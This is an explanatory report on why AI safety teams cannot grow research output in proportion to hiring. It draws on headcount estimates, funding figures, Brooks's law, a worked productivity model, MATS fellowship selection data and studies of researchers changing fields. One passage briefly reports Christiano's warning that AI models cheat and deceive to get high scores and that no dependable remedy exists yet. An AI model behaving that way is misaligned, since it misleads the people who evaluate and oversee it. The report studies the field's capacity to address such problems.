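# Limits on scaling AI safety teams by hiring

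## What it means to scale an AI safety team by hiring

AI safety researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to find and limit the harm those systems could otherwise do. Some test new models for dangerous abilities. Others study models' inner workings (interpretability) or look for ways to keep untrustworthy systems under control. A related group works on law, policy and public advocacy.

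Scaling an AI safety team by hiring means adding people so that its research goes faster. Research speed usually grows more slowly than team size, because later hires tend to be less suited to the work than earlier ones, experts spend time training newcomers, larger teams spend more of their time coordinating, and some research cannot be divided among people.

### Who does the research, and how many they are

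AI safety researchers work for four kinds of employer. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, have their own safety teams. These companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research test models or study how to control them. Governments run institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute, and universities have research groups that often form around one professor.

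There is no official register of people working on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) counts them organisation by organisation and estimates a total of about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400. The technical total includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI, 50 at the UK institute and roughly 130 in university groups. More than half of the technical researchers are therefore at nonprofits and small firms. McAleese used team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and describes the final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess.

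*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column of 18 March, gives a newer estimate that covers only the companies. The companies had declined to give staff numbers, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to work them out. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. According to the full text of the column in Mint, the firm crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. It counted broadly, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and fellows on temporary contracts.

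Three of the four companies replied that the figure was too low, but again declined to supply a better one. Anthropic objected that its safety work is spread across all its key teams and that 119, its share of the 373, "materially understates" the number of people who reduce AI risks for a living. xAI did not respond. Olson concedes that a search of public data probably misses some staff. The total of 11,000 also quickly became outdated. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), citing the company's stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 about 21 months earlier.

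Glass.ai estimated that Anthropic had 119 safety staff, while McAleese estimated 40, with only six months between the two estimates. Some of the gap may be real growth, but different definitions probably explain more of it. Glass.ai included people who secure systems against attack or protect users' mental health, while McAleese counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. Readers of McAleese's post thought the company figures were too small, and one argued from the pattern of past revisions that the technical count could be short by 50 to 100 per cent. The narrower definition is still more useful for questions about hiring, because newcomers to safety research have to learn it from people who do it.

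There seems to be no reliable count of AI safety staff for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, recommends that someone publish one. McAleese estimated that the number of technical staff grew by 21 per cent a year, a rate at which it would double in a little over three and a half years. This estimate is rough because the method assumes that each organisation has been its 2025 size since its founding, which inflates the early counts and makes growth look slower than it was.

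### Money, people and the calendar

Many AI safety organisations that want to grow no longer have to find a donor first, as they did for a long time. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the charitable money in the field. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder's head of AI safety grantmaking reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on a path to more than $1 billion in 2026. According to the same post, the field has "more promising projects than there are people to work on them".

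Employers give similar accounts. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, told Business Insider that her 35-person organisation could raise the money to grow many times over but lacked the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview. Funders also say they receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see, which *help us find founders for new ai safety projects* gives as the reason for its search for founders.

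These statements come from people who are recruiting and so have a reason to stress the shortage. They also describe a shortage of people who meet a given standard, not of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's count of the whole field a year earlier. The review finds that senior researchers who can work independently and mentor juniors are scarce.

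Money is still a constraint in some places. Independent safety work in China has almost no funding, partly because the rules on Chinese philanthropy make independent organisations hard to fund, as ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* explains. People disagree about whether money is also a constraint in the United States and Britain. A recruiting post from Coefficient Giving, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argues that tens of billions of dollars are held up because very few people can vet projects. One commenter replied by naming five organisations, including METR and Apollo, that could put another $10 million to good use immediately.

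The post's author replied that some good groups want other donors so they can stay independent, some could spend more but would achieve too little per dollar, and others are waiting because no grantmaker has time to look at them. By this account, an organisation can run short of cash while funders still have money to give, again because of a lack of experienced staff, this time at the funder.

Slow growth would only be a nuisance if safety teams had decades, but recent measurements suggest they have much less time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively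 attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster gains within a year or two. In the lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano adds that there is not yet a dependable remedy for models that cheat and deceive to get high scores.

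A recruit's value depends on how much time is left after they learn the job. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez reports Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving's calculation that if only the next year counts, and a person needs three months to learn the field, find a job and get up to speed, nine useful months remain. Someone who takes L months to become useful in a window of T months contributes for a fraction 1 − L/T of it. If L is three months, that is 75 per cent of a one-year window and 95 per cent of a five-year one. So the prospect of rapid AI progress makes it more urgent to hire now, but also means that each month of learning uses up a larger share of the time left.

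### Brooks's law

The best-known warning against hiring in a hurry comes from software. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) the computer scientist Frederick Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Gren (2019), in *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law*, sets out the three causes that Brooks gave:

- Newcomers need training. They have to learn the technology, the aims of the project, its strategy and its plan of work, and their teachers are the same people who would otherwise be writing the software. While they learn, they also make mistakes that others must repair.
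- Communication grows. More people on one task means more people who have to keep one another informed, and this takes time from everyone.
- Some tasks do not divide. On those, extra staff make no difference to the finishing date.

Gren also proposes a psychological cause, which is that a group that gains members has to settle its roles, goals and habits again before it works well. This argument is based on general research about groups, not on a test with software teams. Gren found only one scientific article that examined Brooks's law closely, and in that study people who joined early enough did rescue the schedule.

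Brooks's claim is about late projects, which have a fixed goal and little time left. The team spends time training new people before the deadline, but much of the benefit comes after it. A safety team that expects to work for years is in a better position, because its new hires can make up for the time spent training them.

A safety team may be worse off than Brooks's programmers in two other respects. First, his three causes apply even if the new workers are as able as the old ones, whereas a safety team must also consider who is in its hiring pool (the people it could realistically recruit for this work at this time) and how much relevant competence they would bring (skill and knowledge they can apply to this particular research). Second, a software manager can hand out pieces of a specification, however poor, but much of the difficulty in research is deciding what to work on, which a newcomer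 cannot simply learn from a plan.

### Average, total and time

Disputes about hiring often fail to distinguish between a team's average competence, its total output and the time it needs to reach a result. The same decision can improve one of these and worsen another. An invented case can illustrate this, and adding each limit on hiring to the case in turn can show how the limits combine.

The example team has 20 researchers, each of whom produces one unit of research a month. It hires 20 more at once. If the new researchers were as good as the existing ones, needed no training and didn't slow anyone down, the team would produce 40 units a month instead of 20. Its speed-up, the rate of progress after the expansion divided by the rate before, would be 2, the same factor by which headcount grew.

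Suppose instead that each newcomer, once trained, produces half a unit a month. Total output then rises from 20 units a month to 30, a speed-up of 1.5. But average output per person, which can stand in here for average competence, falls from 1 unit to 0.75.

The general condition is simple. Let q be what a newcomer produces in a month, and c the output that colleagues lose each month by helping that newcomer or correcting mistakes. Total output after the expansion is then

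20 + 20(q − c).

If q is a new hire's competence relative to the team's current average, and c is the output the team loses by taking on the hire, measured in the same units, then hiring lowers average competence when q is below 1 and raises total output when q is greater than c. When q is between c and 1, the team becomes weaker on average but more productive overall. A manager who rejects everyone below the current average gives up that output. The opposite mistake is to count q and overlook c, which budgets seldom include.

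Training brings in the calendar. Say that for the first three months, the period of onboarding, newcomers produce nothing and each costs the experienced researchers a quarter of a unit a month. Output drops to 15 units a month, and then climbs to 30. What this does to a finishing date depends on how much work is left when the newcomers arrive:

| Work left when the team hires | Time to finish without hiring | Time to finish with 20 new hires |
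|---|---|---|
| 60 units | 3 months | 3.5 months |
| 90 units | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 120 units | 6 months | 5.5 months |
| 240 units | 12 months | 9.5 months |

In the top row, the project was three months from completion and the new staff delayed it by two weeks, an example of Brooks's law. With more than 90 units left, the same staff help the project finish sooner. Even on the year-long project, though, doubling the headcount saves only about a fifth of the time. Over a fixed year, the enlarged team produces 315 units instead of 240, a gain of 31 per cent, which is well below the eventual 50 per cent increase in its monthly rate.

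The table also assumes that any researcher can take up any part of the work. Suppose the 120 units were six experiments that each took a month, that each experiment was designed from the result of the previous one, and that no experiment could use more than 20 people. The team would then need six months whether it had 20 researchers or 40.

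## How the quality of hires changes as a team recruits more people

An employer who can tell strong candidates from weak ones hires the strong ones first. The next round draws on the remaining candidates, who are weaker on average. For the example team, this lowers q, a newcomer's monthly output after training, even before counting any output lost to training and coordination.

### Taking the strongest candidates first

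Suppose 400 people could realistically do the example team's work, and its 20 researchers are the best of them. Ability in the pool follows a normal distribution, and z is a person's ability in standard deviations above the pool's average. About one candidate in six has a z above 1, and one in 44 above 2. Each person's output is exp(0.5z), so an extra standard deviation of ability multiplies output by about 1.65.

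The average z of the best fraction p of the pool is φ(k)/p, where k is the cut-off that leaves that fraction above it and φ(k) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. The best 20 of 400 are the top 5 per cent, with a cut-off of 1.64 and an average of 2.06. Doubling the team to 40 extends it to the top 10 per cent, which lowers the cut-off to 1.28 and the average to 1.75. The first 20 still average 2.06, so the second 20 must average about 1.45.

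To turn ability into output, one adds up exp(0.5z) over everybody above the cut-off. The total is proportional to 1 − Φ(k − 0.5), where Φ is the share of a normal population that lies below a given point. This comes to 0.126 for the best 20 and 0.217 for the best 40. The second 20 therefore add 0.091, or 72 per cent of what the first 20 produce. The same calculation works for hiring further down the list:

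| Candidates by rank | Average ability (z) | Output per person (existing member = 1) | Team's monthly output after hiring this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 2.06 | 1.00 | 20 units |
| 21–40 | 1.45 | 0.72 | 34 units |
| 41–60 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 47 units |
| 61–80 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 58 units |

From here on, each newcomer to the example team eventually produces 0.7 units a month, not the half unit assumed earlier. Doubling headcount to 40 researchers raises output to 34 units, a speed-up of 1.7, and quadrupling it gives a speed-up of about 2.9. The drop in quality is largest between the first two groups because very high ability is rare, and then it flattens out. The last person in a group is also below the group's average, which matters to a manager deciding on one more offer. Candidate number 40 would produce about 0.66 units.

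The model assumes a fixed pool, but new candidates enter the field over time, and quality falls when a team hires faster than good ones appear. Another 400 candidates of the same kind would include another 20 as good as the first 20. If 100 such candidates enter the field each year, a team can spread its 20 hires over four years without lowering its standard.

Candidates can also rank differently for different kinds of work. Some evidence comes from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 trainee researchers with about 100 mentors at a time. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application records, finds that mentors in interpretability gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while mentors who work on controlling or overseeing AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills. A team that opens a new line of work can therefore hire from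 near the top of a different ranking. The example describes the harder case, in which a team hires twenty more people for the same work.

### Unequal output and imperfect judgement

The figure of 72 per cent depends on how much output differs between people. If each additional standard deviation of ability multiplied output by 1.28, the second 20 hires would produce 85 per cent as much as the first 20. If it multiplied output by 2.72, they would produce half as much. Hiring weaker candidates therefore lowers average output more in research where a few people make most of the progress than in research where steady, competent work is enough.

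It also depends on how well the employer can judge people. Let r be the correlation between the employer's assessment and real ability, where 1 means perfect judgement and 0 means picking at random. Hiring by a noisy assessment has the same effect on newcomers' relative output as hiring perfectly from a pool with a smaller spread, because exp(0.5z) in effect becomes exp(0.5rz):

| Effect of one standard deviation of ability | Second 20 relative to first 20, perfect judgement | The same, with r = 0.5 |
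|---|---|---|
| Output × 1.28 | 85% | 92% |
| Output × 1.65 | 72% | 85% |
| Output × 2.72 | 50% | 72% |

The fall in the last column is gentler mostly because the first 20 hires are worse, so it is not an advantage. With r at 0.5 and the example's spread of output, the first 20 produce about 35 per cent less than the first 20 hired under perfect judgement, and the second 20 produce about 24 per cent less than the second 20 hired that way. An employer with r at 0.5 who hires 40 people gets only about 13 of the 40 best.

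The MATS records give a rough idea of how large r is in practice. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, one part of the analysis, compares what reviewers knew about fellows at application with the ratings mentors later gave them. In three successive cohorts, the application explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings, equivalent to correlations of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The summary gives a figure below 25 per cent, which two of the three cohorts exceed. The scores of a central review panel alone explained 16 per cent of the variation in one cohort and 18 per cent in another, a correlation of around 0.4.

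These estimates are rough. Each is based on 55 to 86 fellows, and a formula fitted to so few people looks more accurate than it would be for the next cohort. On the other hand, the figures probably understate how well the process works over the whole applicant pool. Only admitted fellows have ratings, and because they have all passed a demanding selection, they are harder to tell apart from each other than from the weakest applicants. Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure, since a single general impression of each fellow accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in ratings.

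Scores on CodeSignal, a standard programming test, predicted who got into MATS but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings in three cohorts. This may again be partly because everyone admitted had scored fairly well. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues found in a meta-analysis of hiring and university admissions that combining test scores and other evidence by a fixed rule predicted later performance better than an expert's overall judgement, even when the expert knew the job and the organisation well.

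Many safety organisations deal with noise in assessing candidates by relying on people they know. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that the strongest signal was having worked with a candidate directly, or a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. This signal is probably much better than an application form, but it only exists for people already close to the field. An employer who insists on it can assess candidates well but has fewer to choose from.

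If 3,600 new candidates with the same spread of ability as the original 400 became available to the example team, and it judged them perfectly, the 20 it picked would each produce nearly one and a half times as much as an existing member. The figure falls to 0.79 with r at 0.5 and to 0.69 with r at 0.4, which is slightly worse than the 0.72 that the team gets by going further down a list of people it knows perfectly. A much larger pool is therefore worth almost nothing to an employer who cannot pick out its best members. The comparison also assumes that the newcomers' skills carry over to safety research, but experienced people lose some of their advantage when they change fields.

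### Machine-learning skill in IT consultancies

Coefficient Giving paid for a search of one such outside pool, IT consultancies, which are firms that clients hire to build and run their computer systems. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked in these firms for people with machine-learning research skill. They defined a qualified person as someone who can train a language model from scratch, turn a written method into working code, find out why a training run has gone wrong, and follow new research papers. The person should also have public evidence of these skills, such as papers or code.

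The team screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning services, which together had 3.27 million employees. It then used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many of these employees met the definition. The central estimate was 1,121, or roughly one employee in 2,900, with an 80 per cent interval from 252 to 3,165. The central estimate is nearly twice McAleese's count of technical safety researchers.

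The qualified people are unevenly spread. The method found none in 126 of the firms, while about 890 of the 1,121 worked at 81 firms. About half of the total worked at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, although the giant firms employed most of the staff. A recruiter would therefore do better to approach a small specialist consultancy, or the right unit of a large one, than to advertise across the industry.

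To make the estimate, Schons and colleagues combined three keyword searches with the judgements of three language models. They measured how often each method was wrong using 585 profiles that two people had first labelled by hand. The combination recognised 79 per cent of the qualified people and correctly rejected 93 per cent of the others. This is accurate enough to sort a few hundred profiles, but not to find people as rare as one in 2,900. Applied by itself to 3.27 million employees, the combination would wrongly accept about 240,000.

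The calculation avoids this by assuming a starting share of qualified people, from 10 per cent in firms with fewer than 100 staff to 0.1 per cent in firms with more than 10,000, and then adjusting it up or down based on the profiles. The total for the largest firms therefore depends heavily on the starting assumption. For many of these firms the team had only keyword counts, because it used language models to read only about 250,000 profiles in total.

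When the method was checked on well-known AI companies, its central estimate for Anthropic, which then had about 2,000 employees, was 9 people with machine-learning research skill. Schons and colleagues call this implausibly low. They attribute it to starting assumptions meant for consultancies and to the fact that no language model had read the individual profiles. The starting assumptions seem to matter more, because language models did read the profiles of OpenAI's staff and accepted between 397 and 845 of them, yet the final estimate for OpenAI was 96. If some consultancies also employ far more researchers than their size suggests, the method will have undercounted them too. The figure of 1,121 is therefore better evidence that such a pool exists than of how large it is.

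LinkedIn profiles cannot show whether people can do the work, so the team also ran a practical test. It approached 97 companies, more than half of them from outside the 403. Twenty applied, and eight went on to a three-day trial in July and August 2025. Each firm supplied the equivalent of two full-time people, who had to add a method of "unlearning" (removing particular knowledge from a trained model) to an existing research codebase. Two machine-learning researchers scored the results. Three firms scored above 90 per cent and earned a full recommendation for technical safety work, two earned a conditional recommendation, and three failed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, AI models from the same summer, scored between 30 and 40 per cent. Newer models have long since overtaken them.

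The pass rate of five in eight covers only firms that wanted the contract, got through an application and chose whom to send, so it does not measure the share of consultancies that could do safety research. But the three high scores show that some people outside the field can do a difficult, well-specified piece of safety engineering in three days. Fees ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, though two firms did the trial without charge.

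Even the most capable firms preferred an outsider, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the project's goals and direction. Schons and colleagues call this person a "vision holder". The consultants could supply much of the labour in a research project, but they would take up the time of vision holders, whom safety organisations are short of. In the example team's formula, a consultant's q might be high on a well-specified task, but c, the output that colleagues lose, would also be high.

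### Why fellowships turn so many people away

Junior researchers, meanwhile, are competing for places. Most new researchers enter the field through fellowships, temporary traineeships that often last a few months. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the review that forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish such programmes in 2026, reports that many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants and that many admit fewer people than they have room for. Both findings come from the reviewer's own unpublished research, so they are hard to check.

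The programmes have trouble filling their places despite having 30 or more applicants for each one. Few of the applicants may be good, the programmes may be failing to recognise the good ones, or they may be limiting their intake because more graduates would have nowhere to go.

The acceptance rate alone cannot settle this, because the same people apply to several programmes. If the same 1,000 people applied to ten programmes with 30 places each, every programme would accept 3 per cent of its applicants, yet 300 people, or 30 per cent, would get a place somewhere. A rate below 3 per cent is therefore compatible with a fairly small number of applicants, a substantial share of whom get a place.

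According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, one of the field's best-known fellowships. Mentors considered 804 of them in the final stage and ranked 189 as people they would like to take. The programme made 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7 per cent, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Mentors therefore wanted 50 per cent more people than received offers, so the pool of applicants does not look shallow, at least for work under a mentor. Anthropic reports something similar about its own fellows programme, which has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. More than 65 per cent of them have published work from their fellowship.

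Selection is imprecise. Applications correlate with later ratings at 0.3 to 0.6, so many rejected people near the cut-off must be as good as many of those admitted. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that reviewers with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. When a programme leaves places empty because the next candidates fall just below its standard, it is relying on assessments that can barely distinguish them from candidates just above it.

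Better selection may still help less than hoped. Mentors' average ratings of MATS fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, and moving part of the review to a central panel produced no visible improvement. *MATS fellow selection* concludes that the quality of the applicants limits the programme more than the scoring method does. This is plausible, but mentors may be judging fellows against others they have recently supervised, in which case the average would stay the same whether fellows were getting better or worse.

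A shortage of jobs is the hardest of the three explanations to dismiss. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, which suggests that earlier graduates found posts without much difficulty. But those cohorts were small. If 80 per cent of 2,000 fellows did the same in 2026, the field would need about 1,600 new posts in a year. Based on McAleese's totals, it gained around 230 a year between 2022 and 2025. Growth has probably sped up since then, and some of the 2,000 will have completed two programmes or will return to a degree. Even so, the field seems unlikely to have posts for most of them.

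*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 people who had gone directly between the MATS and SPAR fellowships. They might have been unable to find jobs, but this might equally be normal progress, because *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes fellowships as a ladder from introductory programmes to demanding ones, and SPAR and MATS could be two of the steps.

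Employers' accounts help explain why there are so few posts. Teichman's interviewees at MATS said that talented juniors were plentiful, but that each senior researcher could supervise only a limited number before the quality of guidance fell. Organisations therefore looked for people who needed almost no supervision. Headcount limits also stopped a few large employers from growing even when they had the capacity. New organisations would create posts outside those limits, but they would need senior people too.

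This evidence suggests that a fair number of candidates can run experiments on somebody else's research programme, but few can choose the programme. Teams overlook some capable experimenters through poor selection, and the shortage of people who can choose a programme limits the number of jobs for experimenters. A q of 0.7 is therefore a reasonable guess if the example team hires 20 more researchers to work under direction. If it needs 20 people with research taste (the ability to choose promising questions and drop poor ones without constant guidance), its pool may be far smaller than 400, and quality would then decline more steeply.

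### What higher pay can buy

An employer with money to spare can offer higher pay, which may enlarge the hiring pool by bringing new people into the field. It may instead draw a researcher from another safety organisation, in which case the employer gains, but the field gains only if the researcher is more useful in the new post. Or the extra money may go to people who would have done the same work for less.

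Whether extra salary money mainly adds researchers or raises pay depends on how much the supply of researchers responds to pay. Economists measure this by the elasticity of supply, the percentage increase in the number of workers that follows a 1 per cent increase in pay. If the money a field spends on salaries doubles and the elasticity is e, the number of researchers grows by a factor of 2^(e/(1+e)) and pay grows by a factor of 2^(1/(1+e)). With an elasticity of 1, both rise by 41 per cent. As the elasticity approaches zero, nearly all the extra money goes to higher pay.

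Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, applied this reasoning to American research and development spending, most of which goes to salaries. Using data from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, Goolsbee found that scientists' and engineers' pay rose significantly when the government spent more on research. Earlier estimates had treated the extra spending as extra research, so they may have overstated the effect of the policy by 30 to 50 per cent. Companies without government money also had to pay their scientists more, which made their research more expensive.

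The pattern across occupations supports this explanation. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), an article on the study, the data ran from 1968 to 1994, when much federal research money went to defence. Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills defence projects needed, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers. People cannot quickly retrain as aeronautical engineers when salaries rise, so in the short run the projects had to compete for existing ones.

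More recent work on inventors suggests an even weaker response. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) estimates that when the value of patents in a research field rises by 1 per cent, the number of inventors applying for patents in that field rises by 0.14 per cent. The figure was 0.17 per cent for 1970 to 1995 and 0.07 per cent for 1996 to 2019. If researchers responded to pay as inventors respond to patent value, with the 0.14 per cent figure, doubling a field's salary budget would bring in about 9 per cent more researchers and raise everyone's pay by 84 per cent. Patent value is only a stand-in for inventors' pay, so this is an illustration and not a forecast for AI safety.

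The same economists describe another way high salaries can fail to add research. When researchers are scarce, an established firm may pay above the market rate partly to keep them away from new competitors. A frontier AI company can have a similar effect on a small nonprofit without intending to. If the company hires two of the nonprofit's senior researchers, total headcount in safety stays the same, but the nonprofit loses their research and the juniors they could have supervised.

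However, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that public money attracted private research instead of displacing it. They studied 26 industries in rich countries over 23 years, along with thousands of French firms. A 10 per cent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research in the same industry by 5 to 6 per cent. The number of research workers also rose by more than their pay did, which would be surprising if supply were as rigid as Goolsbee thought. The estimates for jobs and pay are less secure than those for spending, because most of them became too imprecise to support a conclusion when the researchers used changes in defence budgets to isolate the effect of public funding.

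The two findings are easier to reconcile if the additional research workers came from other industries or countries, as Moretti and colleagues suggest. One industry can grow this way even when the total number of scientists barely changes. AI safety is tiny compared with the rest of the AI industry, so salaries like those METR offers could in principle attract many capable machine-learning engineers. But higher pay cannot quickly increase the number of people with years of experience in safety research. It will mostly move these people between employers, so an employer that wants the field to grow would have to spend the money on training. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, made a similar complaint about American policy, which had paid firms to employ more scientists without checking that universities would train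 them.

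## What experienced people lose when they move into a new research field

Someone who moves into AI safety from another field keeps general skills such as programming, designing experiments and finding flaws in arguments. But they don't yet know which problems matter, which methods people trust, what others have tried without success, or whom to ask. Competence in the new field depends on both the skills and this knowledge, so a strong person from elsewhere usually starts below the level their record suggests.

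Failed attempts are especially hard to learn about because researchers seldom publish them. A newcomer can spend two months on an idea that an experienced colleague would have talked them out of in five minutes.

### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues measured this loss across science in *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025). They compared the journals each paper cited with those the same author had cited in earlier work. The size of the "pivot" is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the lists share no journals. An author who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally has a pivot of 0.5. Hill and colleagues applied this measure to millions of papers, and a similar one to millions of patents.

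The further researchers moved, the less impact their work had. About 7.4 per cent of the papers for which researchers moved the least were among the most cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with 2.2 per cent of those for which they moved the furthest. This drop in impact appeared in nearly every part of science and patenting, and it has grown over the past five decades.

The loss for an ordinary paper is smaller than these percentages make it look, because a small shift in the average greatly changes how many papers clear a high bar. If impact follows a bell curve on some scale, and a pivot moves the curve without changing its width, a fall from 7.4 to 2.2 per cent means a shift of about 0.57 standard deviations. A typical paper by someone who moved a long way would then outrank about 28 per cent of the papers by people who stayed put.

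People who choose to change fields may differ from those who stay. Some leave because their old work was going badly. The COVID-19 pandemic offered a better test, since it drew in researchers for reasons that had little to do with their own careers. Papers on the virus were cited often because so many people wanted to read about it, but those by researchers who had moved furthest still had less impact than those by researchers who had started closer to the subject.

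Hill and colleagues also found the penalty at every career stage, among more and less productive researchers, and under different kinds of collaboration and funding, so inexperience or a lack of money cannot fully explain it. Citation habits cannot fully explain it either, because manuscripts with large pivots were also published less often, and patents with large pivots had less market impact. Papers with large pivots also made little use of established combinations of earlier knowledge, as one would expect from authors who do not yet know which ideas in a field belong together.

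A reviewer of an earlier version, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought that the benefits of pivoting needed more attention and that the rewards might come later. The measure does tend to capture the early, difficult part of a move, because once a researcher has published in a new field, that paper counts as earlier work and the next one is a smaller pivot. An employer who needs results within a year or two still faces that early difficulty.

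Some of the penalty may come from the people who judge newcomers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programmes are at a disadvantage if they change discipline, even though they have little expertise or reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage. However, the applicants who changed discipline and got in were less likely to graduate than their classmates, and no more likely to produce exceptional research. This suggests that prejudice in admissions committees isn't the whole explanation, because applicants who had cleared a higher bar should have done better than their classmates.

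Researchers may lose less from a move later in their careers. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* estimates that a researcher who becomes more specialised by one standard deviation gets about 26 per cent more citations per paper, and that the gain is smaller later in a career. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* finds that the most productive scientists change topic less often than others in the first 12 years of their careers, but more often after that. That pattern is only a correlation, and young scientists may switch because their current topic is not producing results. A change of topic is also usually a smaller move than a change of field.

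### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Scientists seem to know that they lose something by changing fields, and they ask for a lot of money to do it. Myers (2020) estimated how much in *The Elasticity of Science* by studying calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Each call set aside about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children.

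Myers's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), written for a general audience, explains the method. Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the aims of each funding call, then looked at who applied. If scientists apply for work far from their own only when the sum offered is large, their choices show how much money makes up for the distance. The calculation also has to allow for competition, since a larger sum attracts more rivals and lowers each applicant's chance of winning.

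By this method, a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million in funding to change their research by 30 per cent, more than any common NIH grant provides. According to the abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered small, required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The amount evidently depends on the version of the model and on how one measures a change of direction.

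According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a funding call's similarity to researchers' past work affected whether they applied much more than the money available did. Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A well-funded call therefore mainly attracts people whose work was already close to the subject.

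The $4 million is research money for staff and equipment, which a scientist might win while keeping their job, and not the salary a safety organisation would have to offer. Recruits who worry about AI risk may also want to move without extra money. But safety funders should expect a similar pattern when they announce grants on a new topic, with most good proposals coming from neighbouring fields.

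Targeted grants can still be worthwhile. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. The funded scientists published more than the unfunded ones, and their work was closer to the aims of the call, though both effects faded after four or five years. The targeted calls also attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the calls' extra cost.

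### The burden of knowledge

A field can also become harder to enter as it progresses, because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Jones (2008) calls this the burden of knowledge in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*. New researchers can respond by studying longer, which leaves less of their career for research, or by learning a narrower part of the field and relying on colleagues for the rest.

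Jones, who later worked with Hill on the pivot penalty, looked for both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999 and found the ages of about 56,000 inventors in public records. The average age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33, and inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields between patents. The result on age is less secure than the one on teams because the inventors whose ages Jones could find were not a random sample.

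Jones found that inventors in fields with more to learn made their first invention at about the same age as inventors elsewhere, but were more specialised and worked in larger teams. Jones estimated how much there was to learn in a field from the number of earlier patents behind each new one, counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Jones's explanation is that people choose their field, and few would enter one that required extra years of study for the same income, so they learn a narrower part of it instead.

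AI safety is much younger than most sciences, so a newcomer has less to read. As results build up, new researchers will probably specialize in one line of work, as inventors did. Specializing lets them contribute sooner, but they then need colleagues who can tell them how their part relates to the rest of the field.

### From AI capabilities to AI safety

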